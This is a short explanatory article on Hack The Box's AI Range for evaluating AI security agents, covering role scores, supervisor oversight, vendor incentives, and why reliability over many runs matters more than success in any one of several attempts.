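In December 2025, Hack The Box introduced AI Range, a set of controlled environments for testing security agents. It later added an edition that companies can use to evaluate agents for security roles. According to Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles*, a company connects its own agent, assigns it a role and lets it work independently. The company then receives a score for the role and a pass or fail for each environment. It can repeat the test when the model, software or data changes, since an update could make the agent worse at a task it used to handle.

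Hack The Box's exercises also test whether the people who supervise agents can recognise errors in an agent's reasoning and decide when to intervene. Their skill matters because a weak agent with a good supervisor may be safer than a strong, unsupervised one.

The descriptions come from the vendor, which benefits when companies test often. A buyer should ask whether agents that pass also perform well in real use. Hack The Box could check this by comparing scores with customers' records of missed attacks and false alarms. The buyer can also run the agent alongside its existing team, on a copy of its own network, before giving the agent permission to change anything.

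The choice of score matters as well. An agent that handles a task correctly 80 per cent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in 12 attempts, so it would do very well under the rule OpenAI used for CTF challenges. Its chance of getting all 12 right is

0.8¹² = 7 per cent

A security team that receives the same kind of alert every day needs the agent to be right nearly every time, so the team should judge the agent by its failures over many runs.
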